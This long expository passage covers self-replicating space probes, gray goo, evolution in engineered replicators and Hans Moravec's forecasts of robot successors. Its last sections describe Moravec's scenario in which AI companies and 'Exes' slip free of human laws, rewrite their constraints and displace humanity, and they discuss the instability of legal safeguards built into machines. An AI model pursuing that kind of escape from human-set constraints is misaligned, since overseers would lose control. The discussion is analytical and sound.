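Error correction can make faulty copies much rarer. Suppose each probe stores its instructions three times and, for each bit, uses the value found in at least two of the stores. If each stored bit has a 10⁻¹² chance of being wrong, the chance that two stores are wrong in the same place is about 3 × (10⁻¹²)², or 3 × 10⁻²⁴. For instructions of 10¹⁰ bits, the chance of a faulty copy is then about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. If one new probe settles at each of 100 billion stars, the expected number of altered copies falls from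 a billion to 0.003, so there would probably be none in the galaxy. Ellery similarly argues that engineers can make copying as accurate as they like by using redundant codes, though this requires more memory. Freitas's 1980 design already had six separate data stores.

The calculation assumes that the three stores fail independently. If they share a power supply or a reading device, one fault can spoil the same bit in all of them, and the majority vote won't correct the error. If only one error in a million is of this kind, the rate of faulty copies becomes 10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁰ bits, or one in 100 million. This is about 300,000 times the earlier figure and would put a thousand altered probes into the galaxy. Using stores of different designs, far apart in the ship, would help in a way that adding more of the same type wouldn't.

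Voting among the three stores can't correct a design flaw, because all three contain it from the start. If the stopping rule fails whenever a system has two suns, every probe has the same fault and error correction preserves it. The probes can't evolve because they don't vary, but they can all get out of control in the same way.

Damage also builds up between copyings. Suppose radiation gives each stored bit one chance in 10¹² per year of flipping. Over a 50,000-year flight, each bit's chance of flipping is 5 × 10⁻⁸. If the probe compares its stores only on arrival, about one set of instructions in 13,000 contains an error that voting can't fix. If it compares and repairs them every year, this falls to about one in 700 million. The checking equipment therefore has to work for the whole flight, far longer than people have kept any machine running.

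The checking equipment can fail too. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) addresses how to correct faults in the equipment that corrects errors. Von Neumann had already met this problem in the 1950s, when he considered taking majority votes with unreliable parts. It is less serious for the instructions than it sounds. If a probe's voting device breaks, 99 percent of its copies still receive perfect instructions, including those for a working voting device. The fault becomes hereditary only if an error occurs in the part of the instructions that describes the device. If that part is a million bits long, the chance of such an error is about one in a million per copy.

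### Decay without a changed bit

The same article separates errors in data from errors in physical parts, which no code can correct. In *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?*, Kowald (2015) proposes an explanation of the silence based on physical errors, drawing on cell biology. Ribosomes, the structures that make proteins, are themselves partly protein, so inaccurate ribosomes produce even less accurate ones. Below a critical accuracy, the errors grow until the cell can't make working proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above it, the error rate stabilizes, as it normally does in living cells.

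Von Neumann's automaton doesn't pass on ordinary damage to its body. Kowald argues, however, that the body builds the copy. A probe whose tools cut slightly inaccurately makes tools that cut even less accurately, although its instructions remain perfect.

In his deliberately simple model, a probe after n generations works at a fraction S = qⁿ of its original quality and takes 425/(S − 0.1) years to build the next one. He sets q at 0.95, a loss of 5 percent per generation, so the first copy takes 500 years. Each copy takes longer than the last, and copying stops when S falls to 0.1, after 45 generations. With stars five light years apart and probes flying at a hundredth of the speed of light, the first 100 light years take 29,000 years, the next 100 take another 114,000, and the expansion never passes 225 light years.

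The result depends heavily on q. With a loss of 0.1 percent per generation, the probes would get about 11,500 light years from home before they failed, and with a loss of 0.01 percent they would cross the galaxy. Quality also does not have to fall at all. In the nineteenth century, toolmakers learned to make flat plates without a flat original to copy, by scraping three plates against each other in pairs until they all matched.

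Kowald agrees that a probe could be made accurate enough to avoid the catastrophe, but argues that nobody would want to build it. Greater accuracy requires more inspections, more rejected parts and more equipment, all of which slow down copying. Kowald expects that even aliens who live for a few thousand years will care about the nearest stars and settle for less accurate probes that fail later. This is a sensible account of what most designers would choose, but, like Sagan and Newman's argument from prudence, it has to be true of every designer, including any who want descendants or monuments on the far side of the galaxy.

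*A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) raises more basic difficulties. Materials age, and it is unclear which could survive a flight of 10,000 years or more. Nobody has worked out every step from asteroid ore to finished machine parts without supplies from Earth, even for iron. The metallurgist suspects that the galaxy may be quiet because replication is harder than theorists assume, an explanation that would apply to every civilization, whatever its motives.

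Aging is a real problem for Tipler's cheap probe, which takes 50,000 years to travel five light-years. At a tenth of the speed of light, the trip takes 50 years and aging matters much less, but Tipler estimated that a fast probe would cost about 10¹⁴ dollars at the fuel prices of the time. He expected the price to fall a thousandfold in 400 years.

### Probes that eat probes

Three other correspondents in *Physics Today*, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj, predicted that probes would eventually cannibalize each other, because another probe is a richer source of material than rock. They thought the only real question was how soon the probes' mechanism for recognizing each other would break down. Dneprov's crabs also cannibalized each other once their restraint failed, but they had run out of ingots. A probe at a new star has an asteroid belt to itself, and finding another probe may take more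 effort than the refined metal is worth.

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, argues that even if predators appear, they can't catch up with the outermost original probes. The original probes spread outward from the home star at full speed, while the predators start later, from the place where the mutation happened, and also have to stop to copy themselves. Wiley allows one exception, in which predators arise independently at enough places around the home star to hem in the original probes.

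Forgan treats the predators mathematically, using equations that ecologists apply to foxes and rabbits. At each star there are R ordinary probes, the prey, and P predators, both counted in thousands:

dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

dP/dt = fRP − gP

Here b is the rate at which prey copy themselves, K is the number of prey a star can support, and d is the rate at which predators destroy prey. Predators turn prey into new predators at rate f and die at rate g. Further terms describe how both kinds move between neighboring stars in a network of 500.

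The predator and prey populations rise and fall with a period of about nine million years, and in the basic version of the model they settle. The second equation balances when R = g/f. Forgan sets both rates to 1 and K to 20, so a star that could support 20,000 prey ends up with about 1,000, along with some 430 predators. The 500 stars together still have about half a million prey. When conditions vary from star to star, the populations keep fluctuating but don't die out, so Forgan rejects predation as an explanation for the silence.

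That conclusion is probably right, though the model makes it easy for the prey to survive. If predators were a thousand times better at turning prey into copies of themselves, the populations would balance at one prey probe per star, and bad luck would often wipe it out. The equations can't show this because they allow fractions of a probe. Even so, the solar system would be empty only if the predators found every ordinary probe and then starved.

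*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) revises Forgan's assumptions. It supposes that engineers would design probes to recognize even mutated probes as their own kind, so a predator appears only when a further mutation breaks this recognition. The original probes would then have no reason to spare the predators and could attack them. Both changes make it harder for predators to take over.

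Ellery thinks predators are unlikely to evolve, because probes that make two copies per generation could occupy the galaxy in only 24 generations. That would produce enough probes, since the population triples each time and 3²⁴ is about 280 billion, but they would not travel far enough. Ellery assumes each flight lasts 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light, or ten light years, so 24 flights cover 240 light years in a galaxy 100,000 light years across. Lineages that reach the far side need thousands of generations. This leaves far more time for mutation, so Ellery's case against predators depends on error correction.

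### Probes that hunt civilizations

David Brin, an American physicist and novelist, suggested in his 1983 survey "The Great Silence" that some early civilization may have released "deadly probes", which copy themselves and destroy any species that reveals itself by radio. Their builders could have feared all strangers, or a mutation could have made the probes deadly. Fred Saberhagen had already written stories about such machines, which he called berserkers.

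Sagan and Newman have to assume that every civilization behaves well, but Brin's idea requires only one exception. His idea also explains why nobody is broadcasting. It requires that the probes have not yet detected Earth or have not had time to respond, which is possible because people have been sending out strong radio signals for only about a century.

Deadly probes are more likely to come from deliberate design than from mutation. Destroying a distant civilization takes time and material and doesn't help a probe make copies, unless the civilization is using the same asteroids or fighting back. A mutant that hunted for radio signals would usually copy itself more slowly than other probes, and further errors would tend to disable its ability to hunt. Designers who wanted probes to stay deadly for millions of years would need very good error correction.

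### Limiting the number of generations

A cautious civilization could let its probes copy themselves but limit how many times they do so. In *The prospect of von Neumann probes*, Ellery describes a safeguard modeled on telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, which get shorter as a cell line divides. A counter in the probe would run down with each copying, and at zero the probe's computer memory would degrade. Benford had likewise expected a wise society to restrict its probes, keeping them within a few hundred parsecs, or roughly a thousand light years, of home.

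If the counter allows 24 generations and each flight covers ten light years, the probes explore a sphere with a radius of 240 light years, containing about 230,000 stars. The builders get nearly everything they could use within their lifetimes, and the rest of the galaxy stays free of probes. Such a limit explains the absence of probes here better than total abstention does, because it requires less restraint from the builders.

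But a counter has the same weakness as the stop signal for Dneprov's crabs, because selection favors any probe whose counter fails. Suppose an error in any of 1,000 bits would jam the counter. Without voting, the chance of this is one in a billion per copy, or about 1 in 4,000 for the whole sphere if each star gets one new probe. If a thousand civilizations had taken that risk, there would be about a one in five chance that at least one had released a probe that could replicate without limit.

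## Gray goo and whether engineered replicators must evolve

A self-replicating probe weighs hundreds of tons and takes decades to copy itself. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described replicators about as small as bacteria that would copy themselves in 15 minutes. These replicators, called assemblers, would build things by putting molecules into place one by one. With the right instructions and chemicals, an assembler could build another.

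Drexler imagines a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals and copying itself every 1,000 seconds. After 36 doublings in ten hours, there would be more than 68 billion replicators. In less than a day they would weigh a ton, and in less than two days more than the Earth, if the chemicals lasted. The danger comes from replicators that can live outside the bottle. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) quotes Drexler's warning that artificial plants with leaves no better than solar cells could crowd out real ones, and that tough artificial "bacteria" that eat anything could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the gray goo problem. The name, which has little to do with color, expresses Drexler's point that replicators able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than a single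 species of crabgrass.

Goo of this kind doesn't have to evolve, because a finished design could consume the world without changing. Evolution would add a different danger, since harmless replicators could lose their safeguards and become goo. Drexler didn't think this was inevitable. Living things descend from ancestors that varied for billions of years, but an engineer can design a replicator that lacks the ability to evolve. In a 1990 afterword, he compared a replicator built for a vat of special chemicals to a car, which couldn't accidentally gain the ability to live in the woods on tree sap.

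### Making every error fatal

Von Neumann let his automaton survive some mutations because he wanted to know how machines might become more complicated. Freitas and Merkle instead list "nonevolvability" among the requirements for an acceptable design. In 1999 and 2000 they helped draft safety guidelines for the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded. Under one guideline, designers should encrypt a replicator's instructions so that any copying error will "randomize its blueprint".

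If a machine stores its instructions as a plain string of bits, a flipped bit changes only one instruction, so an occasional error can be useful. If the designers encrypt the string so that every decrypted bit depends on every stored bit, a single flipped bit turns all the instructions into noise, and the constructor builds nothing that works. In von Neumann's scheme, an error in the description of D gave the offspring a modified D′, but with this encryption it gives no offspring. The designers would have to choose a cipher that spreads each error over the whole file, because some common methods would garble only a block of 128 bits or flip just one bit of the result.

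A simpler safeguard is a checksum, a short number that the machine calculates from its instructions and compares with a stored value before it builds anything. A 32-bit checksum misses about one garbled copy in four billion. Freitas's smallest workable replicator has about 70 million atoms, so a kilogram of replicators would contain roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ machines. If one in a million had garbled instructions, about 140 machines in every kilogram would still pass the check.

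A longer checksum would fix this, but a reader commenting on Yudkowsky (2007), *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, points out that if the checking device itself breaks, the machine may go on working with altered instructions. Encryption avoids this problem because a machine whose decrypting device breaks can't read its instructions and stops. Majority voting among several stored copies, as on a space probe, makes errors rarer, and encryption makes the remaining ones fatal.

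In 1989, Merkle also advised against giving artificial replicators the ability to reproduce sexually, advice that he and Freitas repeat. Sexual reproduction would make the replicators' offspring more varied, as it did for the robots in Hogan's novel.

### Instructions from outside

A more thorough safeguard is to give the machines no plans at all. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and pioneer of cryptography, described this design, called the broadcast architecture, in papers such as *Self Replicating Systems and Low Cost Manufacturing* (Merkle, 1995). One ordinary-sized computer keeps the plans and sends out commands, for instance as pulses of pressure. Vast numbers of tiny constructors carry out each command simultaneously, such as moving an arm one nanometer to the left. After enough commands, each constructor has built another, which then follows the commands too. A constructor that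 leaks out of the tank receives no commands and does nothing.

The constructors' copies get their design from the computer, much as Dick's claws got theirs from the factory. A constructor stores no plan that could mutate, though one with a crooked arm might still build others with crooked arms. Freitas and Merkle compare the constructors to a cell's ribosomes, which can number up to ten million and build proteins by following messages copied from the cell's DNA. But cells evolve, because their DNA is copied with errors and passed on. Likewise, in a broadcast system, the changes that matter are those to the plans in the central computer. One of Yudkowsky's readers worried more about evolution in the machines' software than in their hardware, especially if a virus got into the programs that run the fabricators.

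The Foresight guidelines also suggest making replicators depend on artificial "vitamins", substances that don't occur in nature. This mainly stops growth outside the factory. It doesn't stop evolution by itself, since a mutant that could do without the vitamin could grow outside. In 2015, American biologists reported testing the idea with strains of *E. coli* that depended on a synthetic amino acid. None of about a hundred billion cells grew without it. This is strong evidence that such dependence can be hard to lose, although the same number of Freitas's smallest machines would weigh less than a milligram.

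### How much warning there would be

Robert Freitas calculated how fast replicators could consume the living world, a process he called global ecophagy. By his estimate, the smallest replicator could copy itself in about 100 seconds. Living things weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms in total and contain enough carbon for 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of diamond-like machines. A single machine would need about 109 doublings, or three hours, to produce that mass. It would take about two hours if each part of a new machine started working as soon as it was finished.

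The machines would also have to travel. They would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point if they drifted on the wind at ten meters per second. Releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to forty minutes.

Waste heat is a stricter limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machinery gives off about 100 megajoules. At full speed, this heat would burn the machines' own food. The last doubling alone would have to take about twelve days to keep the Earth's surface below the boiling point of water. The machines would need about 20 months to finish if they were to warm the planet by only four degrees, which he considers close to the threshold for immediate detection.

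The 20-month estimate is probably too long. Freitas counts 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, for a total of 5 × 10²³ joules, although less than a quarter of that matter would end up in machines. He also calculates that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules. Four degrees of warming corresponds to about 10¹⁶ watts of extra heat, and releasing 10²³ joules at that rate would take less than four months. That would still give people time to notice, but much less time to respond.

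Freitas's fastest scenario is "gray dust", solar-powered machines that float in the air and build themselves from its gases. They could cover the sky in two days, going from one percent dimming to full cover in the last three and a half hours. He proposes dragging a fine net through the whole atmosphere, using 88 kilograms of flying machines released at each of a million sites. One sweep would take about a day, but monitors would give only about 14 hours' warning even if they could detect a hundred-millionth of the final amount of dust. Defenders could still catch up later, because machines that shade one another no longer multiply exponentially. In a mailing-list post, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) doubted that anyone could build such a machine from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen alone, since most larger designs also required heavier elements.

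Freitas considered it highly unlikely that replicators able to eat all kinds of living matter would arise purely by accident, because designing them would take long and deliberate work. But he allowed that they might come from artificial-life experiments, perhaps ones using genetic algorithms, which breed designs by mutation and selection. He therefore called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves on their own, but wanted to let software experiments continue. In the near term, he worried most about simpler replicators that eat a single uniform material, such as tire rubber or the tar in asphalt, and spread along roads.

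### From floating replicators to a factory on a desk

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a researcher on molecular manufacturing, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". They argued that molecular manufacturing can deliver its benefits without small free-living replicators. In a nanofactory, the tiny fabricators are fixed in place and stop working if removed. The factory can build another factory, so production can still grow exponentially, but only when its owner supplies the materials and instructions.

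In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) presented the argument to general readers and called the goo scenario "an obsolete distraction". He wished he had sooner described desktop factories, which would have a fan and small rubber feet and be no more mobile than a printer. He also regretted the catchy name, and thought "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He argued that ordinary manufacturers have no reason to do the difficult engineering goo would require, though he did not claim it was impossible. He thought people should worry more about what governments and companies might deliberately do with the technology, including building weapons that don't replicate.

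The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, lists what goo would need in one tiny package: the ability to move, a protective shell, a full set of blueprints with a computer to read them, a way to digest random chemicals, and a way to build with the results. A fabricator in a nanofactory has only the last of these, and a single copying error could hardly supply the other four.

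### The Price equation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, addressed the general question in his 2007 essay. He was answering the computer scientist Perry Metzger, who had said that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on characteristics. Yudkowsky asked how much selection pressure, and turned to an equation that the American scientist George Price published in 1970. (Price also appears among the writers of the 1950s in Taylor and Dorin's history of self-reproducing machines.)

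In its full form the equation is:

Δz̄ = cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

- z is the value of some trait in one machine, for example 1 if it has the better gripper and 0 if it doesn't. The average over all machines is z̄, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
- w is the number of copies a machine leaves, and w̄ is the average number.
- cov(w, z) is the covariance, the average of (w − w̄)(z − z̄) over all the machines. It is positive if machines with more of the trait tend to leave more copies.
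- Δz is the difference between a machine's copies and the machine itself, and E(w Δz) is the average of w times Δz. This second term covers imperfect inheritance, and Yudkowsky leaves it out of his simplest version.

Suppose half the machines have the better gripper and leave 2.1 copies each, while the rest leave 2.0. The average number of copies, w̄, is 2.05, and the covariance is 0.025. If every copy has the same gripper as its parent, the second term is zero, and the share of machines with the better gripper rises by 0.025/2.05, or 0.012, to 51.2 percent in the next generation.

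If all the machines are perfect copies of one design, every z equals z̄, so (z − z̄) is zero for every machine. The covariance is therefore zero too, no matter how much the numbers of copies differ. A lucky machine may leave a thousand copies and an unlucky one none, but those thousand are identical to the copies the other would have left. Perfect copying also makes Δz zero, so the second term is zero as well and the average never changes. Limited resources and competition therefore do not guarantee evolution, so Metzger's general rule is wrong.

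### When copying is only nearly perfect

No real machine copies perfectly, so Yudkowsky's argument depends on how small the covariance is. Encryption removes heritable errors in the instructions, but a fault in a machine's body might still reproduce itself, as when a robot arm that fails to pick up one carbon atom builds arms that fail in the same way. Yudkowsky calls such faults prions, after the misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. He imagines a beneficial one that lets a machine copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. At that rate, the faulty machines would need about two billion copying cycles to grow from one in a million to half the population, whereas Freitas's replicators run out of living matter after 109 doublings.

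The shortage of food matters because evolution needs a steady supply of new generations. Once the goo has eaten everything, it can build more copies only from the material of destroyed machines, and diamond-like machines would rarely break down. Yudkowsky estimates that less than one further generation might pass before the Sun dies. He finds this the most frightening part of the scenario because nothing interesting would ever happen again.

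He is less convincing here, because he assumes that the machines don't dismantle each other. Dneprov's crabs also ran out of ingots, and then ate one another. A replicator that could dismantle its neighbors would start new generations at once. That won't happen if all the machines are the same and can't digest diamond, but a second design might be able to digest it.

Yudkowsky argues that evolution can produce complex new abilities only if the machines also differ substantially, their differences affect how many copies they leave, and inheritance is accurate enough to preserve an improvement until another can build on it. DNA meets the last condition, with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. Companies don't, because a spinoff may have little in common with its parent. Bankruptcy removes some bad companies, but people design the complicated features of the good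 ones, as they do with Lem's cars and zeppelins.

### A single useful breakdown

One of Yudkowsky's readers objects that a single mutation could be enough. Suppose nanobots copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them, and an error disables the circuit in one nanobot and its offspring. The others stop while the mutants keep doubling. The Price equation does not rule this out, because the covariance between having the fault and leaving copies is very large.

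With so many machines, even very rare faults matter. If one copy in a billion had a heritable fault of this kind, each kilogram would contain about 600 million runaway machines. To keep the chance of any runaway machine in a kilogram below one in a million, designers would have to reduce the fault rate to less than two in 10²⁴ copies.

The damage depends on where the fault is. If a stop circuit breaks, the machine goes on building, but its instructions are intact, so its copies have working circuits. The number of machines then grows by one at a time instead of doubling. Runaway growth requires an error in the instructions, which good encryption would make fatal, or a physical fault that the machine passes on to its copies. The objection therefore shows that Yudkowsky's conditions apply to complex adaptations and not to simple breakdowns, such as the one that kept Anderson's rafts at sea,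 but it doesn't refute the claim that replicators can be unable to evolve.

### Competition between fixed designs

Selection can also act among several designs that each copy perfectly, as long as some multiply faster than others. The covariance is then zero within each design but not across the whole population. The reader who imagined the disabled stop circuit makes a similar point about space colonizers, arguing that a type that is very rare at first could come to dominate the frontier.

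This kind of selection takes time. If a population started with a million machines, one of which copied itself in 900 seconds while the rest took 1,000, it would consume all the world's living matter in about 25 hours. By then the faster design would have grown from one in a million machines to about one in a thousand. The faster design could take over only if machines kept dying and being replaced, or if it consumed the others.

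If replicators of several fixed designs competed, selection could change the mix of machines, which limits the claim that engineered replicators need not evolve. However, selection would stop once one design was left, because it can't create new designs. No machine would gain an ability its designers left out unless they used the results to make new models.

### What safety costs

Another reader of the essay doubts that builders would keep the safeguards, because an encrypted replicator has to keep decrypting its instructions and can't adapt to parasites or to changes in its surroundings. If decryption takes one percent of the copying time, an unencrypted version grows from one in a million to half the population in about 2,000 cycles of 1,000 seconds, or 23 days.

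That version can't arise by mutation, though, because a machine that loses its decrypting device can no longer read its instructions, which are still encrypted. Somebody has to build it, so the objection is that people may choose cheaper or tougher machines over safer ones. This is a weak objection for machines in factories, where the safe design is often cheaper. Freitas and Merkle list smaller and simpler constructors as the first advantage of broadcasting. The objection is much stronger for weapons and other machines that must work far from a transmitter and survive attack.

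### Replicators that vary on purpose

The most serious objection is that someone may build replicators that are meant to vary. Encryption and broadcasting work only if builders use them, and the Foresight guidelines only discourage mutation outside sealed laboratories. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology feared that hobbyists would release many modified versions of goo, as they do with computer viruses. Freitas and Merkle describe an Austrian programmer whose website offered a virus generator in 2003. Visitors could name a virus and choose what it should destroy. If people did the same with goo, they would supply the variation, and the versions that got past the defenses would spread even if each copied itself perfectly.

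This refutes any claim that engineered replicators will never evolve, but not Drexler's claim that engineers can build ones that won't, since a dangerous machine in one laboratory doesn't change how a safe one in another works. Freitas and Merkle accept this distinction, so they want governments to ban dangerous replicators, allow safe ones, and prepare defenses. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had argued for giving up such research, thought a shield of defensive machines would itself be too dangerous to deploy.

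### The present view of the danger

Specialists in molecular manufacturing have mostly stopped treating accidental goo as a serious risk. In the early 2000s, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology put the risk of creating it by accident at zero but warned that somebody might build it deliberately. Nobody has since built a general-purpose assembler of the kind Drexler described. In 2020, Taylor and Dorin remarked that popular discussions of robots and AI seldom mention machines that reproduce and evolve. They thought such machines raise, among other questions, that of the economic disruption a self-copying nanoscale factory might cause.

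Concern about tiny engineered replicators has shifted toward biology. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose proteins and DNA would be mirror images of the natural ones. Immune systems might not recognize them, and viruses and many bacteria-eating microbes couldn't attack them effectively, so they might spread through people, animals and plants. They would resemble the tough artificial "bacteria" that Drexler warned of in 1986. Unlike an encrypted nanomachine, an ordinary mirror bacterium would evolve, because it would copy its DNA with occasional errors, most of which wouldn't kill it.

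## Hans Moravec on robot successors and competition among machine minds

Encryption can make a replicator's copying errors fatal, but it doesn't stop a machine that understands its own instructions from rewriting them on purpose. Hans Moravec, who built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, thought such machines would exist by about 2040. In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), he predicted that they would compete with each other, change much faster than living things, and eventually replace humanity. Like Frank Tipler, he regarded intelligent machines as heirs, and he looked forward to the change.

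### From genes to machines

In *After Life* (1989), an article he adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec traces how information passes from one generation to the next. Human DNA, he says, contains about a billion bits that evolution took three billion years to find. Learning is faster, because an animal that learns doesn't have to grow a new body for each experiment. Once animals could teach by example, and people by language, discoveries could outlive the individuals who made them. Technical society now finds in years what took biological evolution millions of years.

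Lem had recognized that technological evolution needs people, at least so far, and Moravec describes what happens when it no longer does. In the book, excerpted on organism.earth, he expects machines to learn to handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". Culture, which still needs people to carry it on, can then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job".

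He calls this a genetic takeover, a term he borrowed from the Scottish chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who proposed that life began with clay. Clay crystals grow out of a solution, break, and grow again from the pieces. If new layers repeat a flaw in the crystal's pattern, the crystal has a kind of heredity. Some flaws might help it grow, perhaps by holding organic molecules that made it more stable. In time some of these molecules, such as RNA, began to copy themselves. They stored information better than clay and eventually no longer needed the clay. For a while, as the website *The Origin of Life* points out, one organism would have contained two hereditary materials. Moravec thinks people are at this stage now, with genes in the place of clay and culture in the place of RNA.

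The clay theory has little support. Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a collection of comments on it, quotes the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who found no convincing evidence that clay has heredity. It also quotes the physicist Paul Davies, who considers the principle of takeover sound whether or not life began that way. Moravec relies only on the principle, but it is awkward for his hope that machines will carry on human values. Richard Dawkins wrote that if DNA displaced some earlier replicators, they were "utterly destroyed, for no trace of them remains". The clay would have helped RNA get started without passing on any of its own patterns.

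The blog post *An argument against the possibility of a memetic takeover* describes a paper that gives reasons to doubt that culture can ever break free of genes. One is that if a custom leads people to have fewer children, genes that make people resist the custom should spread. But this process is slow and can happen only while culture depends on human brains. With the same five percent advantage as the better gripper, such a gene would take 142 generations, or about 3,500 years, to spread from one person in a thousand to half the population, whereas Moravec expected machines to match people within a century.

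### How he arrived at his dates

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by comparing the retina with computer programs that do similar work. Each of the million fibers in the optic nerve carries a signal about a patch of the image about ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions to compute each signal. Matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second (1,000,000 × 10 × 100). The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose a factor of 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10 trillion instructions per second for the brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he used the volume ratio alone and raised the figure to 100 trillion.

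He then extrapolated the long fall in the price of computing, which he estimated at a factor of a thousand every twenty years. Even a tenfold error in his estimate of the brain's computing power would shift the date by less than seven years. But the method predicts only hardware, and somebody still has to find the right programs. The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether hardware sets the pace of AI, in an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Moravec replied that giving all the equipment to one percent of the AI laboratories would have put them only about seven years ahead.

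Moravec repeatedly revised his forecast for humanlike machines. According to his *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, in 1978 he thought a crash program might produce one in ten years. He later said twenty years, with a computer costing millions of dollars, and in 1988 he said forty years, with one costing $10,000. In 1998 he still said forty years, but with a $1,000 computer. Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) explains that in the early forecasts he had assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo program, which never came. In *Robot* (1999), he expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050.

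Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. He expected home computers to reach 100 trillion instructions per second before 2030, and a graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000 performs roughly that many arithmetic operations a second. He was also right to expect small vacuum robots by 2005, but his schedule for more capable robots was much too early. He expected that by 2010 "universal" robots could do many kinds of housework and factory work. Companies only began taking orders for humanoid household robots in the mid-2020s.

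Moravec compared the progress of AI to a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. By late 2026 the flood had well covered the foothills. No human player could beat the best chess programs, and in July 2025 AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. But machines mastered conversation, which Moravec had put near the top, before housework. He expected them to gain common sense by moving around in the world, whereas companies achieved fluent speech and much of their systems' reasoning by training large networks on text. He had predicted that his time scale would prove "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run", and so far it has been too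 bold about machines' physical abilities and too timid about their mental ones.

He was also right about how machines would pass on what they learn. A large computer can do the learning once, and every copy of the program then starts with that knowledge. Machines can therefore inherit experience, as Rucker's boppers do.

### Tame companies on Earth

In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec describes an economy in which robots do all the work, including management. People are retired from birth and live on taxes that the automated companies pay. Robots can't vote, so people set the taxes and the laws.

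The laws are part of the companies' software. Powerful reasoning programs work out the consequences of a plan, and much simpler programs, whose content people control, judge whether those consequences are desirable. Moravec expects a company built this way to be "happy to die to ensure" its legality. If a company still goes wrong, the others must suppress it, and antitrust rules divide any company that grows too large.

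These companies still evolve, because their automated researchers invent products and human customers determine which companies earn enough to pay their taxes and stay in business, much as car buyers selected for tail fins. This selection favors any method of attracting customers, and Moravec expects the companies to understand people well enough to steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers". Since the customers also vote, a company that can persuade them to buy almost anything could probably persuade them to vote for lower taxes or weaker laws, and it would gain by doing so unless its built-in laws forbade it.

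The science fiction writer Charles Platt also argued, in *Superhumanism*, his 1995 interview with Moravec for *Wired*, that the system looked unstable because police and antitrust rules were a second set of laws for machines that had already broken the first. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said that everything would depend on how people designed the machines and their laws, and that designing them would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

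### Wild minds in space

High taxes on dangerous facilities push the companies to move their research into space. A company may then fail on Earth and leave a working laboratory in the asteroid belt with no owner. Moravec told Platt that the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Humans who want to become machines must also leave Earth, and are paid enough to set themselves up in space. Moravec calls both groups Exes, since they are ex-companies and ex-humans.

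In Moravec's scenario, Exes pay no taxes and serve no customers. Their old laws seldom apply so far from people, and weaken as the Exes rewrite themselves. They compete for matter, energy and space, and one that fails to keep up with its neighbors "is likely to be eaten".

Exes can evolve without copying errors because they change mainly by rebuilding themselves. An Ex can make changes that no animal could inherit from its parents, such as replacing its nerve cells with silicon. Moravec gives a good reason why selection would continue even among designers this intelligent. A mind can't reliably predict things more complicated than itself, and an Ex's rivals may be at least as complicated as it is and are improving too. Prototypes reveal only the problems that show up quickly. Some redesigns will therefore turn out to be mistakes that nobody could have foreseen, and Exes that make too many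 of them will perish, which is why Moravec calls Darwinian selection "the final arbiter".

Moravec also writes that an Ex may divide its mind into a detailed design, which it changes constantly, and a "constitution" of general principles, which it rarely changes. The constitution covers traits such as aggressiveness, generosity and wanderlust, whose effects take too long to appear in a simulation. Occasionally an Ex alters its constitution, by accident or after long study, or adopts part of another's. Constitutions that work well gradually spread.

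Selection on constitutions would be weak if there were few Exes, because luck would largely decide which ones survived, as it did among the last giant crabs on Dneprov's island. Moravec imagines some Exes growing as big as planets, and the solar system has only eight planets. Selection could shape minds more precisely if there were vast numbers of small ones.

### What a mind can afford

In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec describes a population of competing machine minds. Once machines have occupied most of the available matter, they can grow only by using it more efficiently, so they shrink their parts until nearly everything is part of a computer. Programs live in this network and work for memory and computing time. Some build new sections of it, and others sell discoveries or arrange deals. Those that don't earn enough of these to sustain themselves shrink and disappear, or merge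 with others.

A human mind does badly there. Moravec estimates that it would take up at most 10¹⁵ bits, but that a simulated body and surroundings would need a thousand times as much. If memory were the main expense, a thousand bodiless minds could live for the price of one person with a body. To save money, the person might give up the body and then the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, and then replace old ways of thinking with better programs bought from the AIs. Each step makes economic sense, but the mind that remains "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

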